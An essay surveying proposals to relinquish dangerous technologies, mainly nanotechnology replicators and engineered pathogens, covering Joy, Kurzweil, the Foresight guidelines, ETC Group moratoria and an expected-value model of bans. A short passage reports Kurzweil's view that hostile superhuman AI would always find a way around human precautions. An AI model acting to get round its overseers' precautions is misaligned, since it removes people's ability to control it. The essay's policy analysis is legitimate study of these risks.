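# Relinquishing dangerous technologies: broad and fine-grained proposals

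## What does it mean to relinquish a technology, and why was it proposed?

Relinquishing a technology means deciding not to develop or use it, or some part of it, because of its dangers. Broad relinquishment covers a whole field, while fine-grained relinquishment covers only specified dangerous parts and lets the rest of the field continue. Relinquishment differs from ordinary regulation, which allows an activity under conditions such as licences or safety tests, and from a moratorium, which stops an activity only for a set time or until stated conditions hold. It also differs from non-proliferation, which keeps a technology from those who lack it but leaves it with those who have it, as the nuclear powers have tried to do with the bomb.

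An essay that Wired magazine published in April 2000 popularized the word. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could drive humanity extinct, and that people should therefore forgo the most dangerous work in those fields. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* documents writers' fears of runaway "machine life" from as early as the 1910s, but it was new for a leading technologist to share them. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

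Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster of technology, prompted Joy's worries and later became his best-known critic. The two met in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, where Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or merge with them. He gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, but readers learned this only on the next page. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He found a similar prospect in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to outcompete humans for matter, energy and space.

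### Joy's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviates to GNR and which include artificial intelligence, can yield things that copy themselves.
2. Making such things takes knowledge, and does not take rare materials or large plants.
3. Companies are developing the knowledge for profit, in the open market.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore become able to cause mass destruction, by malice or by accident.
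5. People can neither escape the danger nor build a shield against it in time.
6. That leaves relinquishment.

Joy mainly feared self-replication, because a single replicating device can become a great many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. His example from genetics was an engineered plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which a molecular biologist releases after his family is murdered. In robotics, he thought it a small step from an intelligent robot to one that makes improved copies of itself. In nanotechnology, the danger came from assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build almost any product atom by atom. Eric Drexler, who described them in *Engines of Creation*, had warned that a tough replicator feeding on living matter could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists call this the "gray goo" problem.

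That warning rests on exponential growth. Freitas (2000) worked out the arithmetic in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, published in the same month as Joy's essay. If a replicator needs a time $\tau$ to copy itself, the total mass after time $t$ is about $M_0 e^{t/\tau}$. A minimal device of 70 million atoms weighs about $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kg, and the carbon in all living things would supply about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kg of such devices. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 76, so converting all that carbon would take about 76 copying times, or a little over two hours at 100 seconds each. This estimate leaves out heat and distance, which matter a good deal.

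Steps 2 and 3 explain why Joy thought the new century's dangers were worse than those of the last. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. GNR technologies would need none of these, and Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. Governments had also developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas GNR was being developed by corporations, which don't profit from publicising the dangers of their products. There would also be no obvious moment to stop, since each advance is small and sensible on its own.

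Joy considered two ways out before he reached relinquishment. One was to leave Earth, colonising the galaxy with probes that replicate as they hop from star to star. He asked who would answer for the fate of those left behind, which would be most people, and he suspected that the migrants would take the danger with them. (The probes would themselves be self-replicating robots, so this second worry is hard to dismiss.)

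The other was to build shields. Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Clarke added that a total defence might come in a century or so, but the same technology would by then have produced weapons far worse than missiles. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He said only that similar difficulties applied to genetics and robotics, because these technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available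 and the side effects of a shield would be at least as dangerous. He asserted this without supporting it, though a large part of his argument depends on it.

### What Joy asked for, and what he conceded

Joy concluded that the only option left was to hold back the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". A ban on finished weapons would not be enough, because anyone can copy the ideas behind these technologies without needing a material like uranium that has to be mined and refined. He was encouraged by the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which he called a shining example.

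Joy thought GNR technologies would be harder to control than nuclear technology had been in 1945, when nuclear work divided fairly well into civil and military parts, and tests and radioactivity exposed violators. GNR work does not divide like that. For parties to verify that the others were keeping to the limits, they would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", with inspections online as well as at physical sites. The more forbidden work resembled permitted work, the harder he expected verification to be. Companies would have to open proprietary research to inspectors, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property, and everyone would lose some privacy and freedom of action. Joy expected strong resistance to this. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report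 violations publicly, even when doing so would seriously harm them personally.

He also granted that GNR could cure diseases and lengthen lives, that open access to knowledge is a basic value, and that only the threat of extinction could justify reconsidering it. His plan assumed that people could agree "as a species" on what they wanted, but he saw little sign of such agreement. He ended the essay by saying that he was still searching for answers.

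Joy also never listed what to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", which could mean a handful of devices or most of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took him to mean whole fields such as nanotechnology, and thought they disagreed about how specific relinquishment should be. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile from that October, found few practical measures beyond the call for relinquishment itself. Dixon thought Joy's main purpose was to start a discussion, and Joy was by then giving talks or publishing follow-ups at least once a week.

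### Which forecasts held up

Joy's predictions about nanotechnology have held up worst. In 2000, he judged a breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years and expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit elements, to become enormously lucrative within the decade. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and chipmakers still print their circuits on silicon. Kurzweil (2003) made much the same mistake in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, telling Congress that the field's golden age was a couple of decades away.

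Others doubted the gray goo scenario at the time. At that U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called gray goo the "most extravagant fear" about nanotechnology and said he did not share it. A nanotechnology researcher there called the idea "science fiction, not science fact", according to Semiconductor Digest. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* describes the field moving away from free-roaming replicators by the time of Kurzweil's 2005 book, though Kurzweil suspected that the motive was largely political. Joy feared that a simple laboratory accident might cause gray goo, but Freitas thought a replicator able to eat the biosphere was so hard to design that it was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. His argument does not rule out someone building one deliberately.

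Joy's predictions about machine intelligence have a mixed record. He expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot might then be possible. That date has not arrived, but the prediction looks far less fanciful than it did. However, he also expected molecular electronics to supply the computing power and none of the GNR technologies to need large facilities. Training the most capable AI systems takes some of the largest computing installations in the world. Step 2 therefore fails for making advanced AI, but it may still hold for spreading it, because copying a finished system is cheap.

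Joy looks most prescient on genetics. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, and the US government put its full genome online. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) protested in the New York Times with *A recipe for destruction*, which treated the sequence as the design of a weapon. In the passage that Boing Boing (2005) excerpted, they argued that making and releasing the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a blueprint, because it requires no plutonium or enriched uranium. They admitted that synthesizing the virus from scratch would be difficult. Their point repeats step 2 of the argument Joy had made five years earlier, but with a real pathogen instead of a fictional one.

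### Can defence keep up?

If defences can keep pace with self-replicating threats, small groups with dangerous knowledge are a manageable problem, and the case for giving up that knowledge is much weaker. Kurzweil argued that they can, citing computer viruses, which replicate themselves and had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers responded to each new one and wrote software to detect infections early. Kurzweil put the damage in 2000 at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, though he gave no source for the figure.

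In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he attributed the success to responsible practitioners having wide access to the relevant knowledge, and argued that restricting it would have made responses far slower. This bears directly on Joy's proposal to limit knowledge. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy from a group that favoured enhancing human beings with technology, argued more harshly that partial relinquishment disarms responsible people while leaving everyone else armed.

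A natural objection is that computer infections rarely kill anybody. Joy himself had written that replication in a network at worst disables a machine or takes down a service. Kurzweil answered that software already monitored patients in critical care and landed aircraft, so the harm was not always trivial. He also thought that to the extent viruses were harmless, this helped his case, because people are more willing to write harmless viruses and society puts less effort into stopping them. He expected that fewer people would create a replicator that could kill on a large scale, and that the response to it would be far more intense.

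This second answer is probably right about how often attacks would come, but it does not address how much damage a single successful attack would do. Suppose, for illustration, that defences stop 99 percent of attacks. Out of ten thousand computer viruses a year, a hundred get through, and people restore their machines from backups. If there were one attempt a decade to release an engineered plague, the same defences would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that no backup could undo, or nearly 10 percent over a century. A frightened world might stop far more than 99 percent of attacks. But Kurzweil's tiny ratio of damage to benefit is an average over many small failures, whereas Joy feared one large one. Virus defences also improved because people learned from infections, which they could not do after an attack they did not survive. Kurzweil remarked that the vast majority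 of virus writers would not release something lethal, but Joy had always been concerned with the minority who might.

Kurzweil acknowledged that biology was a harder case. He told Congress that scientists working on a defence must take their inventions through the Food and Drug Administration, while a bioterrorist does not, and that nobody can ethically test such defences on people. He proposed faster regulation and more money for defence. Joy moved closer to this position in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* reports that the two called for international agreements to limit the publication of dangerous viral genomes and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. Joy had previously ruled out shields in this field.

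The dispute over nanotechnology is about how much warning there would be. Freitas calculated that the heat replicators produce would make them detectable. A swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, and a faster one would run hotter and be easier to spot. Every scenario he examined left time for early detection, provided that somebody was watching and had defences ready. Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, described an attack that would avoid early detection by heat. The replicators would spread for several weeks while using only one part in $10^{15}$ of the available carbon, then multiply in place. They would consume the biosphere in about 50 doublings, which would take roughly 90 minutes. They would produce almost no detectable heat until the second phase, so a shield would have to find them at extremely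 low concentrations.

Kurzweil answered Joy's autoimmune objection by saying that nobody would give up the human immune system for fear of autoimmune disease. This comparison understates the risk, because an autoimmune disease harms one person, while a malfunctioning planetary shield could harm the only biosphere we have. Freitas, whom Kurzweil quotes, had a better answer. He proposed a surveillance network backed by non-replicating factories, ready to produce non-replicating defenders. These defenders could still malfunction, but they could not multiply out of control. Kurzweil agreed that this would suffice in the early stages, but he expected that defenders would later need to replicate on the spot, which would make Joy's objection apply again.

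Kurzweil abandoned the case for technical defenses in one of the three fields, AI. He wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against hostile AI more intelligent than people, because it would always find a way around their precautions. He proposed instead to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, in the hope that machines developed there would reflect those values. He admitted that this was vague.

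## How do broad and fine-grained relinquishment differ?

Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment of technology and distinguished three levels of it. The first is renouncing all modern technology, as Theodore Kaczynski wanted. The second is broad relinquishment, such as giving up nanotechnology. The third is fine-grained relinquishment, which Kurzweil regarded as part of a technologist's ethics. He kept the distinction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where "Broad Relinquishment" and "Fine-Grained Relinquishment" are neighbouring headings.

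He dismissed Kaczynski's position as neither desirable nor feasible. He also opposed giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, he argued, results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology, and a great many projects pursue it for different purposes, so there is no single programme to cancel. He expected a ban to drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have it to themselves. In a version for CIO Magazine, which Foresight Institute excerpted, he added that pursuing broad relinquishment would distract people from developing laws and defences, which he called a race.

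His alternative still placed limits on technology. Alongside fine-grained relinquishment, he wanted oversight by regulators, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. He remarked that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting on telephone calls. He agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled, so he did not think the dangerous parts could be separated cleanly. His case therefore depends on whether anyone can identify a dangerous part that can be separated, and he offered two examples, both from nanotechnology.

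### Machines that cannot copy themselves in the wild

One of Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment came from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Twelve people began drafting the institute's guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Kurzweil had this principle in mind: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It permits nanotechnology and even some replicators, such as a machine that copies itself inside a factory using a fuel that does not exist in nature.

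*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the ways of complying that the drafters had in mind in 2000. A device could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that no natural environment contains, or carry a termination date. If it stored a description of itself, the designer should encrypt that description to prevent evolution. Any copying error would then scramble the whole blueprint, and nothing built from it would work. When a bacterium miscopies a gene, by contrast, the result is often a slightly different bacterium that still works, and natural selection can act on it.

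In 2004, Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing rewrote the guidelines and changed their position on self-replicating machines. His version, which Foresight Institute published as version 4, consists of scorecards on which developers, industry bodies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Under this version, a good design for molecular manufacturing uses no self-replicating machines, even inside a factory, but other uses of such machines remain possible "in approved and controlled circumstances".

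Two years later Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, directed the objection at "autonomous" replicators, which carry both the machinery and the instructions for copying themselves. He thought non-autonomous replicators could be useful in medicine, and that defenders might need them to monitor the environment and respond quickly to attacks. Each change was reasonable, but the machine did not yet exist, and a group of sympathetic experts had already drawn the boundary in three places within six years.

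The guidelines never had much force. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became their first corporate supporter in June 2000, but two of its senior scientists, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, had helped to write them. Zyvex's president suggested that funding agencies should require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work. Jacobstein conceded that explicit discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made acceptance difficult.

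In 2003, the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, including their release into nature. But according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### Instructions from a central server

Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that contain their own codes for self-replication. Engineers could still build replicators under such a ban by using what Merkle called the "broadcast architecture".

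Living things carry a complete plan of themselves, and so do most designs for self-replicating machines. The broadcast architecture separates the constructor, which does the building, from the computer, which holds the plans. The computer sends instructions to many constructors, for example as changes in pressure. Each constructor carries out the instructions as they arrive, so it doesn't need to store the plan. Constructors can build more constructors this way, but one that escapes cannot, because it no longer receives instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle co-wrote, calls the design "inherently safe" for this reason. The design also makes the constructors smaller and simpler, and lets an operator switch them quickly to a new product.

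Kurzweil thought the architecture was impossible in biology, whereas Freitas and Merkle observe that living cells already use it. The nucleus sends out messenger molecules carrying instructions, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins. The two claims are compatible because they apply to different parts of the cell's machinery. Like a stray constructor, a ribosome can't reproduce on its own, but a dividing cell copies its nucleus too, so the "server" travels with the replicator. The design is safe only if the replicator can't take the plans with it.

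A ban on devices that carry their own blueprints would be stricter than the Foresight rule Kurzweil cited alongside it. The Foresight guidelines mentioned broadcast control as one of several safety mechanisms, and their advice on encryption makes sense only for devices with onboard blueprints.

Both safeguards protect much better against accidents than against malice. Somebody who wants to release self-replicating machines to cause harm will design them to work without the artificial vitamin and to carry their own plans. Jacobstein admitted that a determined group could build such a replicator, though with considerable difficulty, and that a sophisticated adversary could get around most built-in controls.

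### Manufacturing without free replicators

A ban is easiest to accept when the banned thing has no good use. In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that free replicators have almost none. Foresight Institute publicised the paper in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*. According to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves.

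The argument depends on the difference between a factory that can double its capacity and a machine that can copy itself. A nanoscale tool makes almost nothing, so manufacturers would need enormous numbers of them and would want the number to grow exponentially. That growth does not require machines that copy themselves. If a factory of $N$ machines can build another $N$ machines in a day, and capacity keeps doubling daily, there are $N \times 2^t$ machines after $t$ days, even if no single machine could build another by itself. Blacksmiths have long used tools to make more tools, although none of those tools could copy itself.

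Version 4 of the guidelines describes a factory whose specialised machines work like ordinary conveyor belts and assembly robots. They join nanoscale blocks into small parts, and the small parts into larger ones, until the product reaches a useful size. A machine taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". A free replicator, by contrast, would have to fit its own fabrication equipment and instructions into one microscopic package, which would add difficulty without increasing output.

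Nobody has built either kind of system, so the argument rests on designs. Drexler also had a stake in it. He had warned of runaway replicators in the 1980s, and by 2004 he was complaining that talk of them had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology. Still, the argument assumes only that a factory is at least as good as a swarm for making things, which seems likely. If that is true, the industry could forgo free replicators and lose almost nothing. That would not stop someone who wanted a weapon, and version 4 acknowledges that self-replicating machines are theoretically feasible.

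### What a proposal has to settle

Kurzweil's levels measure only how much of technology people give up, so two proposals of the same breadth can have very little in common. Anyone making a proposal must also choose whether to target knowledge, experiments, products or uses, and whether the halt should be permanent or end when some condition holds. They must also decide whether to address one profession, one country or the whole world, and whether to rely on conscience, money or law.

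A campaign by the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had worked largely on biotechnology for two decades, illustrates this. In August 2002 the group called for a moratorium on manufacturing all nanomaterials until US federal agencies had tested the products and concluded that they would not harm the environment, Semiconductor Digest reported. The immediate worry was toxicity. According to ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), companies were already selling sunscreens and cosmetics containing nanoparticles, and regulators did not test a nanoscale material if they had already approved it in a coarser form. Two recent studies had indicated that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice.

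ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) makes a second, much broader demand that molecular manufacturing not proceed even in the laboratory without "broad societal understanding and assessment". The group's news release mentioned only the moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. Semiconductor Digest mentioned both demands and described the broader one as a shutdown of all research and development in molecular manufacturing. The Kurzweil Library's *From Nanotechnology’s Sidelines, One More Warning* (2003), summarising a New York Times story, gave a different end point, international agreements on how to assess and monitor the risks.

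The conditions for ending a halt matter as much as its scope. An agency can end a halt on a powder by testing it and publishing the result. But a moratorium on molecular manufacturing that lasts until society understands it well enough might never end, because nobody can say when that point has been reached. It would then amount to broad relinquishment.

The demand about nanomaterials also changed over time. By July 2004, it covered laboratories as well as new products until governments adopted best practices, according to *Nanotech* (2004), an announcement of a new ETC paper. Campaigners in Britain asked for less in an open letter to the environment ministry, which Indymedia UK (2006) reproduced. They wanted a moratorium on the release of free engineered nanomaterials and a deadline for mandatory regulations.

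Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied to *The Big Down* that a complete moratorium would push molecular nanotechnology underground and could create a dangerous black market, as Nanotechnology Now reported. Kurzweil had made the same objection to Joy. The objection has some force against a ban on laboratory research into a technology with military uses, but much less against the original demand for safety tests, because a black market in products such as sunscreen seems unlikely.

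The table sorts eight proposals by these choices. Joy cited two of them in his essay. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations received in 1946 and never adopted, states would have handed their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

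| Proposal | What people would give up | For how long | Who would stop | What would hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National work on nuclear weapons | Indefinitely | All states | An international agency and sanctions |
| Committee of biologists, 1974 | Certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | Until scientists had assessed the hazards and written guidelines | Scientists in the field | Voluntary restraint |
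| Hans Bethe, 1995 | Work on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Indefinitely | Individual scientists | Conscience |
| Joy, 2000 | "Certain" GNR technologies and the knowledge behind them | Indefinitely | Everyone | Inspections, a code of conduct and whistleblowers |
| Foresight guidelines, 2000 | Replicators able to copy themselves in nature | Indefinitely | Nanotechnology developers | Professional ethics and cheaper insurance |
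| ETC Group on nanomaterials, 2003 | Commercial production of new nanomaterials | During a global evaluation of their effects | Companies | Government orders |
| ETC Group on molecular manufacturing, 2003 | All development, including laboratory work | Until society has understood and assessed it | Laboratories and companies | A proposed international convention to evaluate and monitor new technologies |
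| Kurzweil and Joy, 2005 | Publication of dangerous viral genomes | Indefinitely | Scientists and governments | International agreements |

A broad proposal can be less forceful than a narrow one. Bethe called for a sweeping relinquishment but relied on conscience alone, whereas Kurzweil and Joy wanted international agreements to prevent the publication of a few genome sequences. Their proposal also shows that fine-grained relinquishment can apply to knowledge, although Kurzweil had earlier argued that good defences depend on wide access to knowledge.

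### How broad was Joy?

Joy is hard to place on Kurzweil's scale, and he was probably closer to Kurzweil than his reputation suggests. He thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He wrote that his major concern with genetic engineering was "narrower" than the general debate about modified food, and he identified it as the power to create an engineered plague. On nanotechnology, he wrote that people cannot afford "certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", which is close to the thinking behind the Foresight rule.

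Joy also helped to improve that rule. In May 2000, soon after his essay appeared, he accepted an invitation to a Foresight workshop session on the guidelines. According to Jacobstein, he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. His willingness to help nanotechnology enthusiasts write safety rules suggests that he was not set on abolishing the technology.

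However, Joy's method was broader than his aims. He wanted to limit knowledge, and much of the knowledge needed to build a dangerous replicator would also help somebody build a useful machine. He also found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive. He named no narrow target in robotics. He expected an intelligent robot to lead almost directly to a robot species, so the only safe place to stop would seem to be before anyone builds an intelligent robot. His proposal therefore seems fine-grained for genetics, broad for robotics, and somewhere in between for nanotechnology.

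Kurzweil's account of his disagreement with Joy is also inconsistent. In the same essay, he interpreted Joy as opposing whole fields and reported that they agreed that technology "will and should progress".

### Differential technological development

The Foresight guidelines never endorsed a treaty. Version 4 gives as one reason that even a ban that is 99.99 percent effective could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignore it. Taken alone, this reason counts just as much against a fine-grained ban, since a voluntary rule is unlikely to be more than 99.99 percent effective. The difference is that a ban on the whole field would leave law-abiding people with no nanotechnology to detect or fight a violator's machines, while a ban on only free replicators would not.

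If some people will always evade a ban, the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than whether they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. If a dangerous technology arrives before the defence against it, people are exposed until the defence arrives.

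For example, if a weapon is 10 years away and a defence against it is 14 years away, people will be exposed for four years. Giving up work on only the weapon closes the gap if it delays the weapon to year 15. Spending enough on the defence to have it ready in year 9 also closes the gap. But if both come out of the same field, halting the whole field for five years delays the weapon to year 15 and the defence to year 19, so people are still exposed for four years. In that case, a general halt helps only if people use the extra time for something else, such as building institutions or developing defences in other fields.

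Kurzweil's position was close to this one, because he combined narrow bans with a race to build defences. The legal scholar John McGinnis has similarly argued that friendly AI should advance faster than other kinds and that relinquishment is the wrong response.

It is hard to know what to speed up. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile of the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends finding and accelerating research that would make this kind of nanotechnology more likely to be beneficial, but says its authors are "pretty unsure how" to reduce the risks. One difficulty is that people may prepare for the wrong danger. If governments had acted on the forecasts of 2000, they might have spent two decades on shields against replicators that nobody has built.

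A protective technology can also be dangerous. Jacobstein suggested that defenders could deploy an "immune system" before any attack, and thought it might need replicators of its own. He accepted that skilled technologists could program such a system to attack itself, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. Speeding up work on this defense would mean speeding up work on the replicators that the guidelines were supposed to restrain.

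The safer choices are technologies that help against many dangers and give an attacker little. The Foresight Institute recommended early work on the toxicity of nanomaterials and better models of how nanotechnology would affect the environment. This research would be useful even if no one ever builds a replicator, but it would do little to stop an attacker who built one.

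## When is it worth giving up a technology's benefits to avoid its dangers?

Limiting a technology means giving up some of its benefits in return for some safety. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the technology is, how much good it would do, and how likely the limit is to hold. A short expected-value calculation combines these three factors.

Let $p$ be the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe if people develop it openly, $L$ the loss in that case, and $B$ the benefit of having the technology. Open development is then worth $B - pL$ on average. Let $c$ be the chance that a ban holds, and $u$ the chance of catastrophe if it fails and somebody builds the technology illicitly. Assuming that illicit work brings society no benefit, the ban is worth $-(1-c)uL$. It beats open development when

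$$pL - B > (1-c)uL$$

The left side is the net harm of developing the technology openly, and the right side is the harm that gets past the ban.

With the invented values $p$ = 5%, $L$ = 100, $B$ = 2 and $u$ = 20%, open development loses 3 on average. A ban does better only if $c$ exceeds 85%, because a failed ban leaves the technology with people four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The table compares two broad bans with a fine-grained limit that removes 80% of the risk and gives up 10% of the benefit.

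| Option (illustrative) | Benefit kept | Expected loss | Total | Gain over open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 2 | 5 | −3 | |
| Broad ban, 90% likely to hold | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Broad ban, certain to hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fine-grained limit | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

In this example, the fine-grained limit does better than even a perfect ban. But that ranking depends on the limit removing 80% of the risk, after accounting for people who break it. If it removes less than 24%, the ban that is 90% likely to hold does better. It's quite possible for the figure to be that low if most of the danger comes from malice, because Kurzweil's two examples protect mainly against accidents.

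Raising the stakes strengthens the case for a ban only up to a point. However large $L$ becomes, a ban in this example must still be more than 75% likely to hold, since $c$ has to exceed $1 - p/u$. The ratio of $u$ to $p$ matters more. If illicit builders were no more dangerous than open ones, a ban would need only a 40% chance of holding, and for a large enough loss almost any ban would be worth trying. The formula also undervalues bans that fail late, because it treats a ban that fails after 30 years as if it had failed on the first day, although people could have used those years to prepare.

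Scientists have set a threshold for $p$ at least once. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), the physicist Arthur Compton suggested that losing the war to the Nazis would be preferable to a risk of three in a million or more. If that was his break-even point, he thought the end of life on Earth was about 330,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. The scientists satisfied themselves before the test that ignition was impossible, so they never had to apply the threshold.

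### Lost benefits and lost defences

Joy's critics thought he had underestimated how much people would lose through relinquishment. Kurzweil argued this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in Technology Review with Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He asked how many people in 2001 would want to return to the short, poor and disease-filled lives that 99 percent of humanity had led a couple of centuries earlier. He also called giving up technological advancement "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

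These arguments concern technology as a whole, but $B$ in the formula includes only the benefits that the relinquished part would have added. For replicators that can survive in the wild, $B$ may be close to zero if Drexler and Phoenix were right that factories could do the same work. For genetics as a whole, $B$ would be enormous. Kurzweil's point is therefore a strong argument against broad relinquishment but a very weak one against fine-grained relinquishment.

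In a reply to Joy published by Extropy Institute, the philosopher Max More cited the people whose hearing and sight were being restored by implants, and the billions who would die of diseases that genetics and nanotechnology could cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. The wager favours relinquishment only if relinquishing requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. More thought neither was true, and put the chance of a successful global ban at practically zero. If $c$ is zero, the formula favours a ban only if illicit developers are safer than open ones.

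More went further, arguing that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival. No estimate of the risks could settle this disagreement. But his argument is strange when applied to extinction, which would end the search for knowledge too.

Hughes, a policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, is harder for Joy to dismiss because he accepted that the dangers were real. He objected that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hold back the vaccines, antibiotics and monitors needed against them. In the formula, losing these defences raises $u$. Hughes added that nature also poses threats, such as new infectious diseases and asteroids, so there are "apocalyptic risks on both sides" of the calculation. He suspected that renouncing technology might be more dangerous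 over several decades, though he placed this "at the margins of prediction". He wanted global regulation, backed by inspections and sanctions.

Extending the illustration slightly covers his point about nature. If there is a 1% chance that the technology would have prevented another catastrophe of the same size, a ban must be more than 90% likely to hold to be worthwhile. At 3%, no ban is worth having. These figures are almost certainly too high for natural extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a natural existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century, which would barely change the result. Ordinary pandemics, famines and earthquakes are far more likely, and they belong in $B$ with the lost cures. The argument about lost defences is stronger, but it applies mainly to bans that make no exception for defensive work.

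### Judging a technology in advance

Dertouzos doubted that anyone could fill in such a formula. In the column that began the exchange, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had on balance been good or bad for society. He argued that if people cannot answer that after more than 50 years, they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He wanted to wait to see whether the dangers were "supported by more than our imagination" before stopping any research in computer science or AI.

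Kurzweil replied that Dertouzos's doubt about predicting a technology's effects was beside the point. He argued that people don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. This seems right. Deciding whether cars were good for society means adding up thousands of effects, but deciding to relinquish a technology may require only knowing that one effect would be intolerable. Dertouzos's doubt also applies to benefits, because someone who can't predict a technology's harms can't count on its cures either.

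Dertouzos, unlike Kurzweil, thought that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. That may be true, but it doesn't address Joy's worry about how much damage each evil person could do.

The advice to wait has a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its harms to control it well. Later they know enough, but by then businesses and habits have formed around it. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* quotes Collingridge calling control at that stage "extremely difficult". Dertouzos described the early lack of knowledge, but the policy he recommended leads to the later difficulty. A self-replicating technology would make that difficulty worse, since people might be physically unable to recall it even if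 they had the political will.

Collingridge saw two ways out, gaining more knowledge early and strengthening social control. Neither is easy. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* describes how policymakers, unsure whether biofuels were sustainable, failed to adapt their policies while the sugar industry gained firm control of production. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* treats introducing any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, because some uncertainties shrink only once people use it. This is a sensible way to learn about most inventions, but if an experiment caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

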